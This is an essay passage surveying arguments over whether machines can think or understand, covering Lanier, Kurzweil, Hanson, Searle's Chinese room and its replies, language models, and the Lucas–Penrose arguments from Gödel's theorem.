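Other contributors to Edge had replied to Lanier in the autumn of 2000. Cave reported that Rodney Brooks, who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, urged Lanier to give up the idea that people differ from machines "in some fundamental, ineffable way". If people are machines, then machines can think, because some already do. But this does not answer the argument about software. Lanier's practical difficulties would remain even if the brain is a machine, because a programmer could believe this and still have no idea how to write a program that does what the brain does.

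Brooks also doubted some of the forecasters' claims. In a passage from Edge that the Foresight Institute quoted, he wrote that nobody knew whether self-copying molecular machines were possible even in principle, and compared worrying about them to worrying about the side effects of time travel.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Lanier had named as one of his main opponents, found the essay's aim unclear. In a reply quoted in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (McCarty, 2000), he asked whether the totalists' dream was impossible or whether people must stop them because they might succeed. As a way to combine the two, he suggested that the totalists are wrong about what they will build, but that by trying they will build something else that is evil. Lanier's essay supports this reading, because he expected software to prevent a robot takeover but also expected belief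 in intelligent machines to produce worse software and a more unequal society.

Dennett was not impressed by the quality of the case, though. According to Jacques Du Pasquier (2002), in *Re: Jaron Lanier Got Up My Shnoz on AI*, his advice was "Grow up and do some real criticism". This is harsh on the passages about software, which contain the essay's most specific claims. Dennett himself argued from complexity in the same reply, where he dismissed the hope of soon becoming immortal through cell repair as a fantasy based on underestimating how complicated living things are.

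George Dyson, a historian of technology, addressed the brittleness of software. He recalled that the mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the 1950s how to build a reliable system out of unreliable parts, and argued that it made no difference whether those parts were hardware or code. An ordinary program fetches data from an exact numbered location and fails if the number is wrong, whereas molecules in a cell connect by matching shapes, wherever they are. Dyson expected program crashes to push engineers toward something similar. Von Neumann's method relied on many copies that fail independently, so that a majority gives the right answer. A bug present in every copy makes them all fail together, so bad code is a harder problem than bad hardware. But Dyson was right that brittleness is a property of how engineers usually build software, not of everything that runs on a computer.

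### Does progress speed itself up?

Even if programmers do write the first intelligent machine, the forecasts require progress to keep accelerating afterward. Kurzweil expected this on the grounds that it always had. He and Lanier spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta in late 2000, where Kurzweil showed many slides of exponential curves. Lanier responded in *Postscript Re* (2000) by asking whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted.

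Lanier wrote that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Moon landings, the space shuttle and the recent failed missions to Mars, and conclude that space exploration was inevitably winding down. He also cited a real trend that stopped, the growth of dinosaurs, whose descendants did not keep growing until they could touch the Moon. In 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work and everyone would receive a comfortable income by mail. Productivity kept rising, but people went on working. Lanier also described a singularity in his own childhood, when someone could have plotted the abolition of slavery, votes for women, civil rights and the movements of the 1960s on an accelerating curve that would reach infinity around 1969.

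Kurzweil replied that adding more points only made his trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier thought some calculating machine of 1901 gave better value than a computer of 2001. He added that cheaper computing is always an advantage, whereas large size may or may not help an animal. He conceded that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, then levelling off. But he argued that computing had kept growing because engineers had moved through five technologies in a century, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

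This is a strong answer for the price of computing. Calculations per second per dollar mean the same thing in 1901 and in 2001, so Kurzweil had little freedom to choose his points. Still, five successful changes of technology don't guarantee a sixth. Lanier's criticism is much stronger against the slide that began with the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal first appeared, and ended with modern inventions, because nobody has a unit for comparing those events. People also remember the recent past in more detail than the distant past, so almost anyone who lists milestones will place them closer together toward the present, as a Victorian could have done with a curve leading up to the telegraph and the telephone.

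Two years earlier, the economist Robin Hanson had tried to start a more disciplined debate. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks that September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians mailing list. In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two claims: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past.

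This is milder than saying that nobody can know anything about life after the singularity, and Hanson disputed little of it. Finney (1998) thought that people might still predict some of what superhuman minds would do, just as ants can predict some of what people do. Hanson was now mainly concerned with timing. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that this theory immediately faced problems if economists' usual measures of progress, such as the growth of world output, were valid.

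The economic record fits the theory poorly. Output grew far faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, although human brains had not become faster. Computers then became millions of times faster, but the world economy continued to grow by a few percent a year. Vinge could fairly reply that computers had not yet been doing the research, but then past growth in computing can't show how much research would speed up once they did. Some steps in research may not speed up at all, creating a bottleneck like the one Lanier described in computers. If a tenth of the time needed to develop a new chip goes into building and testing it, even infinitely fast thinking makes the whole process only ten times faster.

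Participants also discussed whether AI might depend on a great many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark answered that even a billion insights would be no obstacle if the rate of discovery rose astronomically, and that nanotechnology or quantum computers might lead to a singularity instead. But people have to find the early insights at human speed, before machines can help much, so Clark's answer applies mainly to the period after the first very capable machines exist. Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it.

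Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, doubted that speed had much to do with intelligence. "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter," he wrote in *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), a column for MIT Technology Review that was mainly a reply to Joy. He saw no technology on the horizon that would make computers intelligent in the normal sense of the word.

Kurzweil answered in a letter, which the magazine printed in 2001 with a rejoinder. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he argued that people intuitively expect progress to continue at its current rate, although the rate itself doubles about every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. Ten decades, each with twice the progress of the last, come to about 10,000 years if the first decade runs at today's rate and about 20,000 if it already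 runs at double that rate. But no one can measure a "year of progress", so the total only restates the assumption that progress doubles every decade.

Dertouzos agreed that transistors would keep multiplying for a while, but people use the transistors, he wrote, "and that's where exponential change stops". He argued that word processors had not enabled anyone to write better than Descartes or Lao Tzu. This is a good argument against expecting human life to improve at the pace of Moore's law, but a weaker one against an intelligence explosion, in which machines would do the thinking and unchanging human nature would no longer limit them.

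Dertouzos was more cautious about machine intelligence than his column suggested. Kurzweil had described talking to a German speaker through a program that translated both sides of the conversation. Dertouzos replied that his laboratory had systems that understood spoken English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only on narrow subjects such as the weather or airline bookings, and that calling them intelligent would be an exaggeration. He concluded that nobody had any basis for saying that machine intelligence would or would not be achieved. If he was right, there was no basis for Kurzweil's dates or for confidence that they were wrong.

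### Would society allow it, or pay for it?

The objections so far concern what engineers can do. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought forecasters also overlooked the rest of society. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) accused forecasters of tunnel vision and of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. In the 1950s futurists had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home, but protesters, regulators and the neighbours of damaged reactors had slowed the industry to a crawl. Genetically modified food had looked unstoppable in 1999, but a year later its makers were struggling with boycotts.

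*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), a longer version, added figures for two failed predictions. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have 4,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Thomas Malthus calculated that the population would double every 25 years and so grow 256-fold in the two centuries to 2000. It grew sixfold, partly because people in cities chose to have smaller families. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but he had assumed that people would keep behaving in the same way.

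These are good reasons to distrust a forecast based only on technology, but they do not show that society would stop this particular technology. A nuclear plant needs a site and a licence, and its neighbours can see it, whereas software improves through a long series of small changes, most of which customers want. Up to 2000, hardly anyone had tried to prevent these changes.

Brown and Duguid also thought there was little to stop. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from matching the learning, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. This was a reasonable description of the robots of 2000, but it could not show what later machines would be unable to do. They also cited experts at an MIT conference, Humanoids 2000, who collectively rated the possibility that robots would "eventually displace human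 beings" at zero on a scale from zero to five. That is a very confident answer to a question with no time limit.

Raj Reddy, a pioneer of speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon, raised the question of money. He argued that society would not invest billions of dollars in machines that exceed human capabilities. There is some sense in this, since a company that wants a machine to answer telephones has no need for one that is also a better physicist than any human. But nobody has to decide on the whole investment at once if each product pays for the next, as in Moravec's plan for household robots. A firm whose machine is slightly better than a person also has an advantage over a firm whose machine is slightly worse. IBM had already paid for a computer that could beat the world chess champion, largely for the publicity. (Technology companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars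 in AI, and several of them have openly said that they want to surpass human abilities.)

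## Searle's objection that running a program is not understanding

Searle, who taught philosophy at the University of California, Berkeley, made an objection that did not depend on how good software would become. In his April 1999 review in The New York Review of Books, he denied that even the computers Kurzweil expected would understand anything or have experiences. He based the review on an argument he had published in 1980.

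### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, aimed the argument at a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no, although nobody has told them so. The program could answer such questions too, because it contained a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such programs literally understood the stories and explained how people understand them, a view Searle called strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which uses computers as tools for studying the mind.

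To test the claim, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching its symbols to those in the first. They then give him a third batch, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules a program.

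Eventually the rules are so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His answers to questions about English stories look equally good from outside, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running that program. A program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their shape, but no semantics, so nothing in it determines what the symbols stand for.

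### The chess room and the simulated stomach

Searle adapted the Chinese room to Deep Blue in 1999. A man who cannot play chess receives symbols that, unknown to him, represent chess positions. He looks them up in a book, hands back other symbols and wins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Alan Turing had described almost the same arrangement in 1948. Turing wrote a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that they relate to chess.

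According to Searle, Deep Blue typically looked twelve moves ahead and scored each final position on about 8,000 factors, such as how freely the pieces could move. It then picked the move that led to the highest score. Searle thought nothing remotely like this happened in Kasparov, and that Kasparov's real opponents were the engineers and programmers.

Chess is a convenient example for Searle because few people believe that Deep Blue knew what a game was. But Deep Blue could only choose moves, so the example doesn't show whether it lacked understanding because it was a program or because its abilities were so narrow. A program that could also teach a beginner and explain why a move was bad would be a harder case for him.

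Searle also complained that Kurzweil confused simulating a process with duplicating it. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a stomach to digest a pizza, however perfect the simulation is, and Searle saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a conscious brain to be conscious. He was unimpressed by Kurzweil's prediction that machines would claim to be conscious, since he could already make his own computer print "I am conscious".

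Searle's pizza comparison works if consciousness is like digestion, since a simulated stomach can't digest a real pizza. But simulating some activities produces the same results as doing them. A simulated calculator, for example, gives the same correct sums as the calculator it simulates. Strong AI is the claim that thinking is more like adding than like digesting, so the comparison can't refute it by itself.

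### Is computation in the eye of the beholder?

Searle answered this by arguing that calculators don't really add. He thought computation was like money, which exists only because people treat certain things as money, whereas molecules and mountains exist whatever anyone thinks of them. A calculator is a circuit whose voltages change very quickly, and the changes count as 2 + 2 = 4 only because people interpret them that way. He found the same ambiguity in "intelligence". Searle was more intelligent than his dog regardless of what anybody thought, but a chess computer is more intelligent than Kasparov only in the sense that it produces better results for its users. If computation exists only relative to conscious observers, it can hardly be what makes them conscious. Searle considered this fatal to Kurzweil's entire argument.

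Elsewhere he went further and claimed that some pattern in the molecules of a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. The philosophers David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that a wall is not a computer, because a program also determines what a machine would have done with different inputs. If somebody types 2 + 3 instead of 2 + 2, a calculator shows 5 instead of 4. Anyone can label the movements of a wall's molecules "2", "2" and "4" afterwards, but we can't learn from those labels what the wall would have done with a 3. Searle is right about the meaning of the symbols, since people choose what the calculator's digits stand for. But the calculator would respond in the same pattern if nobody were watching, and most defenders of machine minds care about this causal organization.

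Kurzweil had pointed out that neural networks do not work by manipulating symbols. Searle answered that a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a neural network can. This is correct for the networks engineers use, most of which run as programs on ordinary computers. The man in the room could do all the network's arithmetic on paper and still learn no Chinese. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that the Chinese room would not understand, but thought that a system organized like a brain might. Searle's point about equal computing power does not refute them, because their claim is about how the system is organized. The example of the man does refute them if his failure to understand is evidence about the whole network, which is what the two sides mainly disagreed about.

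### The letters of 1999

The New York Review of Books printed a letter from Kurzweil in May, with a rejoinder from Searle. Kurzweil called the review a caricature. He complained that Searle had ignored his plan to reverse-engineer the brain. He also denied having offered Deep Blue as a superior intelligence. Searle quoted a sentence from the book back at him, according to which Deep Blue had been thinking and Kasparov had not had much time to. (The sentence begins with "One could say", so Kurzweil may have meant it less seriously.)

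Kurzweil accused Searle of arguing in a circle by assuming that the man in the Chinese room understands nothing because he is just a computer. Searle had used those words in his review, but his argument does not depend on them. He replied that he does not in fact know Chinese, and that following a program would not teach him any.

Kurzweil then argued that the story contradicts itself, because a competent questioner would soon expose anything that answered in a language it did not understand. This may well be a correct prediction about what engineers can build, but as a reply to Searle it assumes that whatever passes the questioning must understand, which Searle denied. He thought that once you know a machine works by shuffling symbols, its behaviour is no evidence that it is conscious.

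Kurzweil's main reply was that the man is only the central processing unit, a small part of the system, and that the understanding is spread across the program and the billions of notes the man would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to their meaning, and that the whole system has no way either.

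On simulation, Kurzweil said he was proposing "functionally equivalent" re-creations of the brain. He argued that a properly designed artificial stomach would digest pizza, and that implants already did the work of damaged parts of the nervous system in people who were deaf or had Parkinson's disease. Searle found "functionally equivalent" ambiguous, because his pocket calculator is functionally equivalent to him at producing answers to sums, but not at producing the conscious thoughts he has while doing them. The stomach is a poor example for Kurzweil, because an artificial stomach would digest food with acid and enzymes, whatever program controlled it. Searle had already said in the review that anyone who relies on implants has given up the idea that people are software.

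Kurzweil also wrote that, for Searle, nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters or does something else specifically biological, which is a common misreading. Searle had written in the review that he saw no objection in principle to artificial hardware that caused consciousness "using some chemistry different from neurons", and he quoted the passage in his rejoinder. In 1980 he had said that Martians might have minds although their brains were made of different stuff. He also agreed that a digital computer can think, since the brain can be described as one, and denied only that anything thinks solely because it runs the right program.

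Moravec (1999) also wrote to the magazine. In *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, he estimated that a person carrying out the program by hand would need perhaps 50,000 years for each second of intelligent conversation. At one instruction per second, his own figure for the whole brain gives about 3 million years, so he must have assumed either that the person works faster or that conversation needs only part of the brain. He thought the understanding would be in the changing pattern of symbols on a mountain of paper, not in the person's head, where Searle was looking for it.

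He had a more original reply to the charge that a machine's thoughts exist only in the mind of an observer. We credit people with the ability to attribute beliefs and feelings. A machine with this ability can attribute them to itself, so it doesn't need an outside observer. Searle could answer that a machine's description of itself is one more string of symbols, which counts as a belief only if the machine's symbols already mean something.

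Moravec accepted that his view implied a rock could contain a mind under a sufficiently strange interpretation. He said that a counterintuitive consequence does not refute an idea, and that such interpretations are too complicated for people to use, so the beings in the rock cannot affect us. He did not need to concede this much, because Chalmers's reply about the wall also applies to the rock.

### Kurzweil's longer answer in 2002

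Kurzweil and Searle continued the argument in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2002), which also contains chapters by religious critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kurzweil argued there that Searle's Chinese room reasoning would also imply that brains cannot understand anything, because they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which have no meaning in themselves.

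This shows that a system can understand even though its parts do not. Searle had never denied that about brains, but he thought they have something that programs lack. Kurzweil's parallel is a reason to ask him what that is.

Kurzweil also imagined a larger room in which a hundred trillion people simulated a Chinese speaker's brain, with one person for each connection by his estimate. He was sure that this system would know Chinese but less sure that it would be conscious. He said only that nobody could rule it out, because we have no access to the experience of anything other than ourselves. He agreed with Searle that existing computers did not understand language, since they could not hold a convincing conversation, but he expected future machines to use massively parallel methods more like the brain's.

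### Does the whole room understand?

Searle had responded in 1980 to the objection that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't. He imagined the man memorizing the rulebook, doing all the work in his head, and leaving the room to work outdoors. The man then contains the whole system but still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't know it either.

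John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), answered Searle with an example based on Stevenson's Jekyll and Hyde. If Mr. Hyde carries out in his head a process called Dr. Jekyll, and the process converses in Chinese, everyone agrees that Hyde does not understand Chinese. Jekyll may still understand it, provided that he meets the other conditions for understanding.

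David Cole, who wrote the Stanford entry, has filled in the conversation to make this more plausible. If somebody asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao, the answers will not give Searle's height, breakfast or opinions. If the same program also answers in Korean, with different memories, and denies knowing any Chinese, the evidence points to two speakers, neither of whom is Searle. Cole concludes that if the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle, so asking Searle whether he understands would not show whether the program creates any.

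*Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) also rejects the step from the man to the system, but it argues that Searle was too generous to the computer. The man at least understands his instructions and knows that Chinese is a language with words for things in the world, while a computer starts without even that knowledge.

Searle's best answer is that the critics have no independent reason to believe there is a second mind in the room. They infer it from the room's good answers, but the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He added that a stomach also processes information under some description, so by the critics' standard stomachs would understand too. The stomach is a poor comparison because nobody can hold a conversation with one, but the rest of his answer is fair. The systems reply shows that the Chinese room does not refute strong AI, but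 it gives us no reason to believe that strong AI is true.

Searle later restated his case without relying so directly on the man in the room. He argued that programs are purely formal, that minds have contents, and that syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds. But his only support for the claim about syntax was still the Chinese room. Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that recipes are purely formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Strong AI is a claim about programs running on physical machines. It is consistent with a program on a shelf understanding nothing, just as a recipe on a shelf is not crumbly even though the cake made from it is.

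Some critics agreed with Searle that a computer shut in a room could not know what a hamburger is, but thought that a computer in a robot could, once it had seen and handled some. Searle replied that the man in the room could receive the robot's camera output as a stream of digits without knowing what they were, and would still only be matching shapes. He also pointed out that these critics had conceded his main point by requiring the right connections with the world as well as the right program. Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that the mind is a kind of computer, accepted in 1980 that the right program was not enough. He objected only that Searle's example used the wrong kind of connection, a man shuffling paper, and so did not show that other kinds would fail.

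### What "causal powers" explains

Searle held that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, and that a machine must have equal causal powers to do the same. He called this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains cause minds. Because it is trivial, it leaves open which features of the brain matter, which might be the chemistry, the electrical activity or the pattern of connections. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker thought it was a pattern of connections that processes the right information, in which case a suitable computer could have the same powers.

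Searle liked to compare thinking with photosynthesis, which might be possible with some chemical other than chlorophyll. Chemists can test a new chemical by checking whether it produces sugar, but there is no similar test for understanding on Searle's view, because he did not accept behaviour as evidence once we know that a program produces it. His theory therefore allows for conscious artificial machines but gives engineers no way to recognize one. He admitted as much when he wrote that we have very little idea how the brain produces consciousness, and he recommended finding out before trying to build a copy.

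Gradual replacement makes the difficulty worse. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that responded to every signal exactly as the old neurons did, his behaviour would never change, and he would go on saying that he felt fine. If the chips lacked the required powers, his consciousness would have to fade or stop at some point without his ever mentioning it. This is possible, but Searle could not say when it would happen or which property of neurons the chips lacked.

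### Language models in the Chinese room

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the nearest thing so far to the program that Searle imagined. They learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, and a patient man could run one by hand. A model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per word. At one a second, that is

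200 billion seconds ÷ 31.5 million seconds per year ≈ 6,300 years per word.

At two or three words a second, each second of conversation would take him between 13,000 and 19,000 years, so Moravec's guess of 50,000 was quite good.

Nonzero's essay *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models fatally undermine Searle's claim that computers have syntax but no semantics. The argument has some merit, because a model learns during training to represent words as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, so the program tracks more than the shapes of symbols. Searle would answer that the man in the Chinese room could multiply these lists together for millennia without learning what a hamburger is. That is true, but it leaves open whether the man's ignorance matters.

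Other philosophers have reached Searle's conclusion without using the Chinese room. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meanings only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind of intentions. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the output. Their argument depends heavily on the claim that models lack these intentions, which anyone who thinks a model understands will probably also reject.

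*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes researchers as "deeply divided" over whether the models understand language. It traces the doubts from Searle to Stevan Harnad, who in 1990 compared a purely symbolic system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, and then to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 story of an octopus. The octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. When one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to build a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful advice because it has never encountered the things the words stand for. Language models now give useful advice on many unfamiliar problems, so learning from text takes a system much further than the story suggests, though this doesn't settle whether the words mean anything to it.

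*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that someone could ask the Chinese room for the sum of any two numbers. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits each, so the rulebook cannot list every answer and must contain a method that works for new cases. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) also distinguishes a vast rulebook with a separate reply for every situation from a compact one that reuses a few rules. This difference is a good reason to call the room with the compact rulebook more intelligent, but it would not have persuaded Searle, who said his argument applied to whatever formal principles you put into the computer.

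A model's own statements are weak evidence of whether it understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2024 ChatGPT answered yes when asked whether it understood English words. When asked whether Searle's argument applied to it, it answered that the argument did apply and that it didn't truly understand meaning. This supports Searle's remark about printing "I am conscious", at least for systems that have learned to talk about minds from human writing.

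*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) treats Searle as a forerunner of Alexander Lerchner's "abstraction fallacy", the mistake of confusing a physical process with an abstract description of it. The paper argues that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism but, like Searle, does not rule out artificial consciousness. Metabolism is more specific than Searle's "causal powers", but it is still unclear why it should produce experiences.

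*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) agrees with Searle that a film of a brain or a table of ready-made answers is not conscious. But it argues that a physical machine could have the same internal causal organization as a brain, including how its parts would respond to interference, and that what the machine was made of would then be no reason to deny that it was conscious. This is a better criterion than Kurzweil's "functionally equivalent" because it requires more than the right answers. However, nobody can apply it without knowing which parts of the brain's organization matter for consciousness, which is still unknown.

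## Objections from Gödel's theorem and quantum physics

Searle allowed that a computer might one day behave exactly as a person does and still understand nothing. J. R. Lucas, an Oxford philosopher, and Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician and physicist, went further and argued that no computer could even match what people do, because any program will miss some mathematical truths that people can recognise. Lucas published the argument in 1961. Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and added a theory about where in the brain the extra ability comes from. If they were right, Moore's law could never lead to human-level AI, because the limit applies to computers of any speed.

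### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a machine could check every proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, that no consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove every true statement about whole numbers.

Gödel gave every formula and proof a code number, so that statements about numbers could also describe proofs. For a system F, he then constructed a statement, G(F), which amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G(F), F could also prove by calculation that this proof exists. That would prove the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore never proves G(F), and since this is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

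This reasoning shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995), a review of Penrose's second book, the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman explained that F can itself prove this conditional statement. But by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent F cannot prove its own consistency. To know more than F, a person therefore needs some other way of knowing that F is consistent, and most of the dispute is about whether people have one.

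### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce G(F).
3. A human mind can see that G(F) is true. **(This requires the mind to know that F is consistent.)**
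4. The mind is therefore not that machine, and the same argument works against any other machine.

An engineer could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with a new Gödel statement. Even a machine that follows a rule to add such statements endlessly has one that it cannot prove. Turing had objected that a person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all of them at once. Lucas replied that he only had to outwit whichever machine somebody claimed was equivalent to his mind.

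Step 3 is by far the weakest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* describes Paul Benacerraf's 1967 objection that a formal system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. They might well help him write the statement down, but he still couldn't know it was true without first knowing that the enormous system was consistent.

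The philosopher Hilary Putnam had suggested to Lucas that people are inconsistent machines, to which Gödel's theorem does not apply. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than policy. An inconsistent formal system can prove anything, whereas people who notice that two of their claims contradict each other withdraw one. He also thought that a mind could reasonably assert its own consistency, because it must assume this to think. But people can try hard to be consistent, and assume that they have succeeded, without knowing that they have.

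C. H. Whiteley applied Lucas's argument to Lucas himself, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone except Lucas can consistently agree with it, but this hardly shows that Lucas has a different kind of mind from everyone else. A machine's inability to assert its own Gödel statement may not show much either.

Lucas conceded that a sufficiently complicated system of valves and relays might begin to have a mind of its own, in which case he would say that its builders had created a mind and not a machine. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that Gödel's theorem applies to anything that follows rules, because a complicated system of relays still does.

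### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose worked with computations instead of formulas. Some computations never stop, such as a search for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers. Suppose that mathematicians use a procedure A, which halts only when it has established that a given computation never stops. Number all the computations that act on a single whole number, and apply A to the nth computation acting on n. This task depends only on n, so it is itself one of the numbered computations, say the kth. Now let n equal k, so that A is examining its own run:

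A applied to (k, k) = computation k acting on k.

If this run halted, A would have wrongly concluded that it never halts. So if A makes no mistakes, the run never halts. We can see this, but A cannot report it.

Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not rely on any procedure they can know to be sound (a sound procedure never leads to a falsehood). Most of his critics accepted this. A defender of AI who accepts it must hold either that the procedure in people's heads is unsound or that it is sound but people cannot know that it is. Penrose thought both options very implausible and spent much of *Shadows of the Mind* arguing against them.

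The book also contains a newer argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers set out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995). In simplified form:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method by which I can establish mathematical truths. For short, "I am F".
2. **I know that my methods are sound.** So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
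3. It follows that, if I am F, G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove G(F′).
5. But I have just derived G(F′) from my own methods and the supposition that I am F, and F′ contains both.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever formal system F may be.

This argument is cleverer than Lucas's because nobody has to inspect F to judge whether it is sound. Its soundness follows from my own, which I supposedly know. The journal *Psyche* published nine commentaries on the book, and in his reply Penrose (1996) complained that only Chalmers had discussed this central argument. He thought Putnam's widely quoted newspaper review had also ignored it, along with the book's long treatment of mathematicians' errors and of algorithms too complex to know.

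### Can anyone know that their own reasoning is sound?

Chalmers denied step 2. He showed that certainty about one's own consistency leads to a contradiction even if one's mind is not a computer. Gödel's methods make it possible to construct a statement G that amounts to "I do not believe G". If I believed G, I would know that I believed it. I would also believe that I didn't, because that is what G means, so my beliefs would be inconsistent. But I am certain that they are consistent, so I conclude that I don't believe G. That conclusion is G itself, so I now believe G, and I have contradicted myself.

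This derivation does not involve machines or formal systems. Penrose had blamed the contradiction in his own argument on the supposition "I am F", but Chalmers thought it came from the certainty about soundness. Chalmers also noted that, strictly, the argument shows only that I cannot *know* that I am F, which would still be an awkward result for AI.

Penrose answered that he only had to suppose "I am F", not know it. He also restricted step 2 so that mathematicians only had to be sound about statements that a particular computation never stops. Chalmers's G is not such a statement. As an example, Penrose described an imaginary being that judges these statements and is always right. It can privately trust its own judgments without contradiction. No computer could be this being, but Penrose considered that irrelevant.

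The example shows that complete trust in oneself need not be contradictory, but not that mathematicians are entitled to it, and their history suggests they are not. In *Penrose is Wrong* (McDermott, 1995), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott cited A. B. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody published the flaw in it until 1890. Since mathematicians had accepted a false proof for eleven years, McDermott saw no reason to think that any other period was free of such mistakes.

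Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was concerned with the truths they can establish "unassailably", given enough time and care. McDermott could not find a workable meaning for this word. It can't mean provable in some fixed system, because Gödel ruled that out. It could mean a feeling of certainty, but such feelings have misled very good mathematicians, including Gottlob Frege, whose system for the foundations of mathematics contained a contradiction. Penrose warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, the whole of science would collapse. But science survived Frege's contradiction because other people repaired the system, and a computer could make and repair mistakes in the same way.

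### Is a mind a formal system at all?

McDermott also rejected step 1. Every program follows exact rules, but those rules govern the computer's internal states, and the conclusions the program prints need not be the theorems of any consistent system. He imagined a program that runs without error but answers every input P with the contradiction "P and not-P". If someone showed him a program and claimed that it described his mind, he would have no reason to believe that its conclusions were always true.

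A program can also revise its answers. Lucas had claimed that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. This is true only if the machine at some point marks an answer as final. If it never does, there may be no formal system that could generate exactly the statements it eventually settles on.

Penrose anticipated part of this objection. He imagined robot mathematicians that mark their unassailable conclusions with a star. He proposed simulating every possible version of the robots in every possible environment, so that a majority vote would remove errors due to chance. McDermott pointed out that mathematicians need teachers and colleagues, so the simulation would have to include whole worlds, and nobody could know that such a simulation was sound. A vote also can't remove an error that all the robots make for the same reason.

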